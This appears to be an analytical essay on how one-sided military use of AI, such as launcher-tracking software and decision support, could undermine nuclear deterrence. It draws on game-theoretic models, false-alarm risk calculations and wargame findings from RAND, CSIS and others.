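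Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the task of keeping missile submarines hidden might become "insuperable". In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez later examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found a real improvement only in AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. Sanchez judged that improvement to be incremental and to pose no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find today.

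But even a modest gain in listening range could greatly reduce the number of sensors a hunter needs. Suppose a sensor can hear a quiet submarine ten kilometres away. Covering ten million square miles of ocean would then take more than 80,000 sensors, even if the areas they covered never overlapped. If better processing doubled the range, about 20,000 would be enough. That is still an enormous network, and somebody would have to power it, maintain it and protect it from sabotage.

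A sensor must also report what it detects. Radio barely works under water, so an underwater drone has to come up to transmit or use sound, which is slow and may reveal its position. Horowitz argues that these communication limits, along with the drones' small size and power supply, will make it difficult to track missile submarines in real time. Delays in reporting also enlarge the area to be searched. Six hours after the last contact, a submarine moving at only five knots could be anywhere within nearly 10,000 square kilometres.

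Cote (2019) writes that the difficulty of tracking submarines depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. American submarines sail straight into the open ocean, while Soviet ones had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy could wait for them. Horowitz notes that British and Chinese submarines also have to use known chokepoints, but thinks that deploying enough sensors even there would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

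New sensors can also protect submarines. According to Clark and Walton, China and Russia have lined their home waters with networks of fixed and mobile sensors, backed by aircraft and ships that can attack an intruder. Stefanick (2025) argues more generally in *Undersea nuclear forces* that technologies that might threaten a missile submarine can also detect whatever is following it.

The arithmetic is different for submarines because there are so few of them. A state might have four at sea, each carrying enough warheads to deter an attack by itself. Its plan fails only if the attacker sinks all four. If errors are independent and the attacker has a 0.3 chance of sinking each submarine, that happens less than 1 per cent of the time. This rises to 6 per cent at 0.5 and 66 per cent at 0.9. The defender's plan and the attacker's success both depend on whether one submarine gets away, so there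 is no wide middle range in which the plan has failed but the attacker still can't succeed. As tracking improved, the submarines would stay reassuring for longer than 100 launchers would, but once tracking became very good, an attacker would have a much better chance against the four submarines. If a state keeps only one submarine at sea, its risk is the chance of losing that one.

### Decoys and deceived software

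A state that fears for its launchers can try to lower *p* instead of changing its plan. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, treats mobile missiles and the means of finding them as two systems that evolve in response to each other.

One of the simplest countermeasures is to deploy decoys. If the state with 100 launchers adds 300 convincing decoys, an attacker that needs three warheads for each target would need 1,200 warheads instead of 300. With only 300, it would hit about 25 real launchers and leave 75. But this depends on the decoys staying convincing. If the attacker's software can reject nine in ten of them, only 130 targets remain, and 390 warheads would cover them all.

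Disguising the launchers themselves may work better. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran say that nobody could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite image. They also think a state could cheaply set up hundreds of false transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to produce their radio traffic.

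Machine-learning systems also have a weakness that older methods of analysis do not share. An attacker's image-recognition program combines the brightness of an image's pixels into a score, and somebody who knows how each pixel affects the score can alter them all slightly to push it in the wrong direction. In a simplified program with 10,000 pixels, each with an average weight of 0.01, changing every pixel by 2 per cent of its range shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2. No human would notice the change, but it could easily be enough to make the program classify a launcher as a lorry. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

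A launcher crew can't edit a rival's satellite images, so it would have to deceive the rival's image-recognition program with paint, panels or netting that works from many angles. Researchers have shown that physical changes can work, for instance by altering stop signs to fool self-driving cars. The crew's government doesn't need to steal the rival's program, because adversarial examples (inputs designed to deceive a program) often fool other programs too. Researchers have built a substitute program, found inputs that deceive it, and used them successfully against the original. Defences exist, but in 2020 one group of researchers defeated 13 recently proposed ones. Fetter and Sankaran report that nobody has found either a universal defence or an attack that always works.

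If the defender's planners in the earlier example were sure that their camouflage kept *p* at 0.3, their one-in-five risk would disappear. But they would struggle to be sure, because they can test the camouflage only against their own imitation of the rival's tracking system. The rival may have retrained its software last month or added a radar that the paint does not affect.

Secrecy makes this worse. A state that reveals how it hides its launchers helps its rival find them, so it has good reason to keep its best methods secret until a war. Fetter and Sankaran expect states to do this, and conclude that an attacker could hardly trust its tracking software based on its peacetime performance. That should make a careful attacker hesitate, but deception can't deter an attacker that doesn't suspect it. An attacker with software like the Air Force's, which was right 25% of the time but appeared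 to be right 90% of the time, might strike with full confidence and then face 75 surviving launchers. The deception would have saved those launchers but failed to prevent a nuclear war.

### Can retaliatory forces still hide?

The best-known argument that nuclear arsenals are becoming more vulnerable predates the current wave of AI. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. In their view, more accurate weapons threaten hardened silos, and what they call a revolution in remote sensing threatens forces that rely on concealment. They advise the United States to improve its ability to destroy rivals' nuclear forces and not to reduce its own arsenal.

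Fears that submarines can be tracked have some historical support. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, cited by Winter-Levy, think the Soviet Union was slow to adapt to American submarine hunting between the 1960s and the 1980s, which at times made its submarines easier to track than outsiders assumed. The United States is also becoming worried about its own mobile launchers, because its new army and marine units would fire conventional missiles from vehicles in the Pacific. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) treats their survival against Chinese forces as an open question.

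Horowitz doubts that any of this makes a disarming strike possible. The attacker would have to follow every launcher at once across a large country, get the information to its weapons and hit each launcher before it moves, while the defender tries to hide them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who make the same case in *Foreign Affairs*, add that the attacker must also deal with submarines, silos and bombers in the same few minutes or hours, and can never rehearse the operation. Lalwani asks whether an American president, told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, would believe it.

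They also expect defenders to respond. Some of the measures they suggest are simple, such as driving launchers faster. Doubling the speed quadruples the area an attacker has to cover. More drastically, a state in a crisis could attack the satellites overhead and move its launchers through the resulting gaps, although Lalwani concedes that this would be provocative. Pimpale accepts that defenders have countermeasures but thinks satellites and AI could still locate most dispersed launchers.

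One of the two main objections to a disarming strike is that the attacker must hit everything at once. An attacker with a 0.9 chance (*p*) of destroying each launcher will therefore almost never destroy all 100, but a defender who needs 20 survivors can still expect only ten. The other objection is that the defender can use hiding and countermeasures, which lower *p* and so increase the expected number of survivors. A government in Moscow or Beijing could accept everything Horowitz says about simultaneous attack and still conclude that it needed more launchers or better hiding places.

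A tracking system that fails against one launcher in ten is a greater threat in a crisis than in an ordinary year. In an ordinary year, no sane leader would destroy 90 launchers and receive ten warheads in return, because that would bring an immense disaster on the attacker for no reason. But a leader who has become convinced that the other side is about to fire expects 100 warheads by waiting and ten by attacking first, so using the system looks well worthwhile.

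## How can the rival's response make both sides less safe?

A leader may become convinced that the other side is about to fire even if nobody can track any launchers. AI also speeds up military planning and conventional war, so a rival thinks it has less time to find out what is happening and decide what to do.

### Less time to decide

AI can shorten the time needed to plan an attack, though not a missile's flight time. If a state needs 24 hours to move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and its rival needs three days to plan a large air campaign, the state can leave the launchers where they are until it sees the rival preparing. If software cuts the rival's planning to six hours, the state has to move them before it sees any preparations, or keep them on the road all the time. It faces the same choice if it merely believes that the rival has such software.

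Much of this speed would come from systems with no connection to nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer examine such systems in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Some decision-support systems describe a situation, and their layout and wording alone can steer officials towards an alarming conclusion. Others predict events, which they do well when the answer depends on physics, such as where a missile will land, and badly when it depends on what an opponent intends. Systems that recommend an action may give no reasons that anyone can check. Even officials who fully understand a system's logic may lack the time to question its output.

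Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A cyberattack on a satellite that serves both forces might therefore look to the victim like an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Human planners try to avoid such targets. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that planning software trained on poor data could underestimate this danger and propose a strike on a command post that nuclear forces also use. A reconnaissance drone deep inside a rival's air defences could also be mistaken for a weapon, and if it accidentally crashed into a missile launcher, the rival might think an attack had begun.

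*Against racing to AGI* notes that shorter decision times could also undermine hotlines, since a call helps only if both leaders can take it before they have to act. According to *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, false alarms are especially likely to escalate when a state doubts its ability to retaliate. Tracking and speed are therefore more dangerous together, because they leave a state with more to lose by waiting and less time to decide.

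The effect would vary from state to state. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads away from their launchers in peacetime, so a misjudgement there would take longer to lead to a launch. They also expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term and smaller ones to become more exposed. India has both a small arsenal and slow launch procedures, and if it came to fear for its weapons, it might speed up those procedures and lose the protection they give against its own mistakes.

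Most of this is inferred from the known weaknesses of AI and from Cold War near misses. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* acknowledges that the debate about AI and deterrence is still largely speculative.

### What a worried state can do

Building more weapons is the slowest response. The hypothetical state with 100 single-warhead launchers wants 20 to survive an attack. If its rival can destroy nine in ten, the state needs 200 launchers. It could save time by putting three warheads on each existing launcher, which would raise the average number of surviving warheads from ten to 30. But it would also have 300 warheads to use in a first strike, and its rival would have to plan for that. Each launcher would also become a more valuable target. SIPRI's paper suggests that doubts about surviving an attack by advanced American conventional weapons are probably one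 reason for China's nuclear build-up. The Arms Control Association thinks that a state shocked by a rival's demonstration of launcher-hunting drones might first add warheads to the missiles it can launch on warning. Those warheads would be the ones most likely to be launched on a false alarm.

Dispersal is faster. A state can send its launchers out of garrison and its submarines to sea within hours or days, and an attacker then has to find them. But a force scattering to survive looks much like one preparing to fire. A rival already considering an attack would also want to strike before the launchers left. If the state stores its warheads separately, dispersal may mean fitting them to the missiles, which removes an obstacle to accidental or unauthorised use. Crews also can't stay deployed forever, so the state eventually has to bring them home and become vulnerable again.

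Launch on warning protects the missiles from the rival's tracking software, at the risk of starting a nuclear war over a faulty sensor reading.

A state that fears losing its leaders and communications more than losing its missiles may delegate launch authority to commanders in the field. They could then retaliate even if the capital were destroyed, but any of them could also start a war by mistake or on purpose. If 20 commanders each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of launching wrongly, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.2 per cent a year. Chernavskikh and Palayer instead recommend requiring several people to approve any nuclear use, because a second or third person may notice an error that software has introduced.

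Automation also lets a state retaliate after losing its commanders. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe the argument that if new weapons leave leaders too little time to respond, a machine that will retaliate anyway may deter the attack. They consider the dangers substantial, since an enemy might hack the machine, and it could act too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea, one such state, hinted at automation in a 2022 statement quoted by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. It said that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". It is unclear from the statement whether a machine or an officer with standing orders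 would launch the strike.

A state can also threaten to use nuclear weapons in a wider range of circumstances. It hopes to deter conventional attacks that might threaten its nuclear forces, but its rivals become less sure of what would provoke it. Russia's revised 2024 doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer link this change to Ukrainian drone attacks, some of which used AI and hit bomber bases and early-warning radar.

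The rival's remaining option is to strike first. This might save forces it would otherwise lose and reduce the number of warheads the enemy can fire, but it would also start the war that the other options are meant to prevent.

### How a false alarm could start a war

Suppose, for illustration, that a state's sensors produce one serious false alarm every ten years. If the state has a ride-out posture, its leaders wait for explosions before they retaliate, and since none come, they launch nothing.

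Suppose that the state has adopted launch on warning because it fears its rival's tracking software, and that its leaders have a one-in-50 chance of acting on a serious false alarm. If the chance of such an alarm is 10 per cent a year, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent a year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10 per cent.

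| Serious false alarms | Chance that leaders act on one | Chance of war per year | Chance of war over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 1 in 500 | 0.02% | 1% |
| One in ten years | 1 in 50 | 0.2% | 10% |
| One in ten years | 1 in 10 | 1% | 39% |
| One a year | 1 in 50 | 2% | 64% |

This calculation doesn't depend on how well the rival's AI works, or on whether it was ever deployed. The risk comes from the sensors and procedures of the state that reacted to the AI, so the rival can't remove that risk by making its own software more reliable, even though the missiles would land on the rival. If the rival then adopts launch on warning too, with the same error rates, the chance of a mistaken launch by either side rises to about 0.4 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over fifty years.

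Launch on warning could still be worth the risk if it prevented enough deliberate attacks. With the figures above, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. If a state thought that chance was only 0.1% to begin with, even deterring every attack would not reduce it enough.

A state might hope to get most of the protection at less risk by switching to launch on warning only in a crisis. Say it has one ten-day crisis every five years, and its frightened leaders have a one-in-four chance of acting on a false alarm. If false alarms were no more common in crises than at other times, the risk of a mistaken launch over fifty years would be about 0.7 per cent. But crises bring more military flights, more cyberattacks and more sensors on high alert. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the risk would be nearly 7 per cent, compared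 with about 10 per cent for permanent launch on warning.

The one-in-50 chance stands for what a few people would do in a few minutes. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) article on the American system sets out four possible outcomes of an attack warning. If the warning is false and the president holds back, the result is a close call. If the attack is real and the president responds, the system has worked as designed. The two failures are ignoring a real attack and answering a false one. Making leaders quicker to launch reduces the chance of the first failure but raises the chance of the second.

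AI in the warning system might reject more false alarms, but it might also make the remaining ones harder to question. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a hypothetical case in which an American sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a missile warning. New software has replaced the raw data on the sergeant's screen, so the sergeant cannot check whether the warning comes from a missile, a hacker or a flaw in the algorithm.

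A state can protect its ability to retaliate without accepting this risk if its command system can survive an attack. The Carnegie Endowment article proposes letting the president order a delayed response, which it calls "decide under attack". Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, goes further and wants the United States to give up both launch on warning and the first use of nuclear weapons, and to build a command system robust enough for a second strike. Both proposals are for the United States, which has submarines that an attacker would struggle to find. They would do less to reassure a state that fears its launchers won't survive.

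### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines the logic of striking first. It became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling, 1980). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

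A two-player game shows when fear gives a state a reason to attack. Each state either strikes or waits, and neither loses anything if both wait. Let *f* be a state's loss from striking first while its rival waits, *m* its loss if both strike, and *s* its loss from being struck while waiting.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State strikes** | *f* = 60 | *m* = 80 |
| **State waits** | 0 | *s* = 100 |

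Suppose the state's leaders believe that their rival will strike with probability *p*. If they wait, they expect to lose *p* × *s*. If they strike first, they expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × *m*. Striking first looks better to them once *p* is greater than *f*/(*f* + *s* − *m*). With the numbers in the table, this threshold is 60/(60 + 100 − 80), so they would have to be more than 75 per cent sure of an attack.

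Now the rival acquires AI that can find most of the state's launchers. If the state waits and is struck, it will have almost nothing left to retaliate or bargain with, so *s* rises to 140. The threshold drops to 60/(60 + 140 − 80), or 0.5. A level of suspicion that the state used to tolerate is now a reason for war, even though neither the rival's intentions nor the state's own force has changed.

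Schelling expresses the same rule as odds. A state should attack when the odds of being attacked exceed the loss from attacking wrongly divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. Here the loss from attacking wrongly is *f*, and the loss from wrongly holding back is *s* − *m*, which is what the state would save by striking when an attack is coming. The rival's AI raises that saving from 20 to 60, so the required odds fall from 3:1 to 1:1. If the AI added 40 to the state's losses whether or not the state struck, *m* would rise too and the threshold probability would stay at 0.75. Tracking is dangerous in this model because it increases the loss from waiting without equally increasing the loss from striking. Forces that can survive an attack are calming for the same reason, since they bring *s* closer to *m*, and the threshold approaches certainty as that gap closes.

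The owner of the AI may be tempted too. If its software would let it destroy most of the state's launchers, its own *f* might fall from 60 to 30, which would lower its threshold from 0.75 to 0.6.

A long crisis adds to the pressure. Suppose the state's leaders see a 10 per cent chance of attack on each day of a crisis and believe that peace will follow if they get through it. Striking today would cost them 60 if the rival would have waited that day and 80 if it would have attacked, an average of 62. Before the rival had AI, waiting would have been worse than striking only if they expected the crisis to last at least ten days. With *s* at 140, six days would be enough.

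### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling found that if both governments are rational and fully informed, their worries about each other's worries don't build without limit. Suppose both know there is a 40 per cent chance that the state with AI will attack through accident or irrationality. The other state's threshold for striking first is 0.5, so it waits. The state with AI knows this and has no need to pre-empt, so the danger stays at 40 per cent. If the known chance is 60 per cent, the other state strikes. The state with AI can foresee this and strikes as well, so war becomes certain. With the old threshold of 0.75, the other state would have waited and the chance of war would have stayed at 60 per cent.

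Warning systems are imperfect, and a state that feels threatened can set its own to respond to weaker evidence. It will then miss fewer real attacks but launch on more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to do the same, so each side's chance of attacking by mistake comes to depend on the other's.

In an invented example, each state has a 1 per cent yearly chance of attacking by mistake when it feels perfectly safe, and adds half a percentage point for each point of danger it sees in the other. Both would settle at 2 per cent. Now one state fields tracking software, and the other becomes nervous enough to add 0.9 points instead of 0.5. The nervous state settles at about 3.5 per cent and the one with the software at about 2.7, even though the latter reacts to danger as it did before. If both states reacted more than point for point, the danger would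 keep growing. Schelling notes that a rival with a more sensitive warning system is harder to surprise, which makes attacking it less attractive and could limit the danger.

He therefore argues that a state may benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or even from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares the two rivals to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

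The game gives leaders only two choices, whereas real leaders can also disperse their forces, raise the alert level or telephone the rival. It assumes that leaders know their losses and minimise the average, and it ignores any moral horror they may feel at starting a nuclear war. The result also depends heavily on the numbers. If an attacker would suffer devastating retaliation whatever it did, the losses might be *f* = 95, *m* = 98 and *s* = 100, and the threshold would be 98 per cent. The argument is convincing only if leaders think that going first would save a large part of their country.

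Some evidence also suggests that fear alone does not push people to attack. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in which teams that feared for their nuclear command networks showed no immediate tendency to use nuclear weapons first. Vulnerability did encourage them to delegate or automate launch authority. The threat in the wargame was cyberattacks, not AI that could find missiles. The Modern War Institute article adds that a state unsure of the nuclear balance may hesitate to attack because it can't be sure of success. In the terms of the game, uncertainty about the rival's forces can raise *f* as well as *s*.

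### Attacking before falling behind

A state may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Strategists call this preventive war, and distinguish it from pre-emption, which is a response to an attack that seems imminent. The state's planners may expect 64 launchers to survive an attack today. If they think improvements in the rival's software will leave only 19 in three years, they will expect its threat to retaliate to be weaker later. The state might then decide to force a dispute over territory while it still can, or to attack the rival's satellites or data centres.

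*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this kind of race with an ordinary nuclear standoff. Suppose π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and *D* is the damage to the attacker if it fails. If waiting is safe, and ignoring the fixed cost of acting, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize for success exceeds (1 − π)*D*/π. That threshold is nine times the damage when π is 0.1, and a ninth of the damage when π is 0.9. The paper then considers a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and assumes that the winner would completely dominate the loser, so waiting is no longer safe. If π is 0.5 and *D* is 1,000, a state that would lose nothing by waiting needs a prize of 1,000, but one that expects to lose 300 by waiting needs a prize of only 400.

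In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang tried to base a form of deterrence on this pressure. They expect that if a state were about to dominate others through superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, its rivals would resort to sabotage, possibly including attacks on its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make the standoff stable.

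Critics doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on sabotage before a rival's breakthrough. A government can tell when nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, but it would have to infer from the outside how close a rival's software was to a breakthrough. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Such a vague threat may fail to deter a rival, but a frightened government might still carry it out.

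Others question whether falling behind would be so dangerous. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) think a lagging state could probably protect its nuclear systems well enough to keep its second strike, and could catch up by stealing its rival's models. *Against racing to AGI* argues that domination may require a very large lead, so a state only slightly behind would not be in great danger. These are reasons not to start a preventive war, but they will restrain a worried government only if it believes them.

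*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers how likely a state would be to attack a rival over its AI research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The paper considers an attack more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. It also notes that an AI race could worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

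A government can also prepare to live with a rival's lead, so that it has less to fear from waiting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to become resilient to whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries develop, instead of relying on winning the race or slowing it down.

### Would leaders tie their own hands?

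One objection is that leaders dislike giving up control, so a frightened government would choose safer measures or live with its fear. A president who delegates the authority to launch can no longer be sure of stopping a war, and a dictator who gives generals that authority gives power to potential domestic rivals. Automation is worse still, because a machine can't be persuaded to hold back at the last moment. By Chernavskikh and Palayer's count, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

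The objection is strongest against delegation and automation, and much weaker against launch on warning, under which the leader formally keeps the decision. France, Russia and the United States all give one person the authority to order a nuclear strike. Launch on warning preserves that authority but leaves too little time to use it well. A leader who would never let a machine make the decision may still accept a posture that leaves a few minutes to judge a machine's warning.

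Some leaders may also want to give up their ability to back down. In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating a nuclear threat could work in the same way, because a machine would carry out the threat even if doing so were ruinous. They tested this with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, who read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. In all three experiments, they found some evidence that automated Russian threats were more credible or more effective than ordinary ones, though the results were not fully consistent.

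These experiments measured how a threat looks to its target. Respondents were not asked whether they would automate their own country's weapons, so the results show that leaders could gain from automation, but not that they would choose it. The Soviet Union did build Perimeter, but people remained part of its launch process.

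## What do wargames and experiments show when the sides differ in their use of AI?

Nobody has observed a nuclear crisis in which only one government relied heavily on AI, so researchers have staged such crises as wargames, in which players act as leaders in an invented conflict. They have also surveyed politicians and the public about hypothetical threats, and had language models play the leaders. The results give some support to the argument that one-sided adoption of AI can unsettle a nuclear rival's plans, but they also suggest that a state with a new advantage can be more dangerous than the rival that fears it.

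### How signals get lost

Governments in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do. One side might stop firing for a day to invite talks, or fire a missile into empty sea to show it is serious. A human officer who knows the political background can often guess what such a move means. Software that sorts events by speed, direction and number may classify the missile as an attack and the pause as time to reload. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND expect machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

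People can misread machines too. Fukuda, a Japanese analyst of deterrence, points out that officers may not understand how their own side's deep-learning systems reach decisions, let alone the rival's. If a program makes an enemy ship manoeuvre oddly, for reasons no person considered, an officer may look for a political message that isn't there.

Differences in speed can also cause confusion. Suppose one state needs six hours to gather its leaders and answer an offer, while its rival's planning software records the offer as refused if no answer comes within an hour. By the time the answer arrives, the rival has spent five hours planning on the basis of a refusal that never happened. The slower state may also misread its rival. If the rival responds to an incident within minutes, officials who could never have moved so fast may conclude that it had prepared the response in advance and wanted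 the incident.

### A naval conflict with machines on both sides

Wong and colleagues' wargame included a misreading of this sort. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and America's allies had all fielded AI and autonomous weapons in large numbers, but used them differently. China left many decisions to machines, including a central decision-support system called Laoshi, but people still crewed most of its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on uncrewed vehicles.

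In Fukuda's account of the game, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during exercises near the Senkaku Islands. RAND reports that players used such settings to signal resolve, but China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The bewildered American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.

China next began unrestricted submarine operations, sinking an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. China may have considered these attacks low-risk because nobody had died so far. The United States and Japan decided that the attacks had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have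 considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if play had continued.

RAND concluded that escalation is less likely, and miscalculation less damaging, when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. Escalation is much more likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, because nobody has time to intervene and each loss creates pressure to retaliate. In the game, however, the safer arrangement left China to decide when to escalate.

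The game can't show how much machine decision-making contributed to the escalation. China had both automated decisions and crewed vessels, so the submariners' deaths may have done more than its software to prompt its missile attack. The result of a single game also depends heavily on who plays it, and this one never reached a decision about nuclear weapons. The blockade still illustrates well how people can fail to understand a machine's choice, although an unpredictable human admiral might have confused them just as much.

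In a later game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, American and Chinese uncrewed vessels and aircraft crowded the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players saw a case for American safety protocols to prevent collisions even if China did not agree to them.

### When the rival's AI is an unknown

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in early 2023 to test whether uncertainty about a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the results. All 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and all played Green, a nuclear power. Green's small ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. Both nuclear powers had a second-strike capability. CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate whatever Green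 did, without telling the players.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them identical briefings except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned how capable Purple's AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it to make decisions. CSIS describes the known capabilities as balanced with Green's own, so the informed group had some reassurance as well as more information.

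In the first round, before any fighting, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which CSIS rated from 1 to 6 for severity. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of response ten times, and those who did not know chose it four times. Middling responses that would test Purple's reactions made up 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices and 36 per cent of the informed group's. The average severity did not differ significantly between the groups.

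Purple then attacked bases in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third round, Purple attacked Green directly with conventional weapons, hitting early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back. The informed group replied with limited strikes. The uninformed group chose a significantly harsher conventional response and argued that escalating sharply would end the fighting sooner. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought a nuclear war was.

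The two groups also discussed different targets, though again the difference was not statistically significant. Players who understood Purple's AI considered attacking the systems that supported its leaders' decisions, partly to slow the crisis and give people time to think. Those who did not understand it preferred to destroy Purple's weapons.

Players in both groups wanted more reconnaissance aircraft and sensors near Purple, but feared that Purple's automated warning software could not distinguish this from preparations for an attack. They recommended sending the aircraft and sensors anyway. CSIS considers the fear overstated, because wars are so rare that software trained on past events would probably treat extra reconnaissance as routine. But by the same reasoning, the software might treat preparations for a real attack as routine.

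The harsher third-round response is the best experimental evidence that doubt about a rival's AI can make people more aggressive, but it is not very strong. CSIS reports six statistical comparisons. If they were independent and CSIS used the usual 5 per cent threshold, there was about a 26 per cent chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone.

The lack of other differences is not strong evidence either, because each group had only about 15 people. If 60 per cent of people would choose a harsh response when a rival's AI is unknown, and 30 per cent when it is known, a comparison of two groups this small would miss the difference more often than not. CSIS nevertheless writes that varying levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, though its games varied only what players knew about Purple's capability. CSIS recommends further games that include a rival with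 no AI, and would like more players from outside the United States.

### When one side can disable the other's nuclear command

In the cyberattack wargame by Schneider and colleagues, the two sides differed in capability. Teams of four to six people each played the cabinet of a nuclear power facing an equally strong neighbour. Some teams had an exploit, a way into the neighbour's nuclear command networks (NC3) that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for a while. Some had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Others had both or neither.

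In an initial crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared the region its own. No team used nuclear weapons in that crisis, though some put them on alert. In a more serious crisis, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

| Team's position | Nuclear forces on alert, initial crisis | Nuclear weapons used, serious crisis |
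|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The teams that used nuclear weapons were those with a cyber exploit that could disable the neighbour's nuclear weapons, and the rate of use was highest among teams that had no such vulnerability themselves. Many teams saw using the exploit as the first step in a wider campaign against the neighbour's nuclear forces. In the serious crisis, 43 teams wrote about attacking those forces, and only four of them planned to do so without a cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). One team with an exploit but no vulnerability planned to attack NC3, destroy the neighbour's nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and compel the neighbour to surrender.

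Players whose own NC3 was vulnerable tended to become more careful. In teams that had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 per cent of players said after the initial crisis that the weakness had encouraged nuclear restraint, and 48 per cent said so after the serious one. Some doubted that their own deterrent would work at all. The players' caution is evidence against the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

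But some teams tried to remove the weakness in dangerous ways. One gave lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications, and planned to inform the neighbour. A computer failure mistaken for a cyberattack could then have started a nuclear war. Another team wanted to make its nuclear command autonomous. These plans fit the argument that one-sided integration leads to riskier plans, although neither team intended to attack first.

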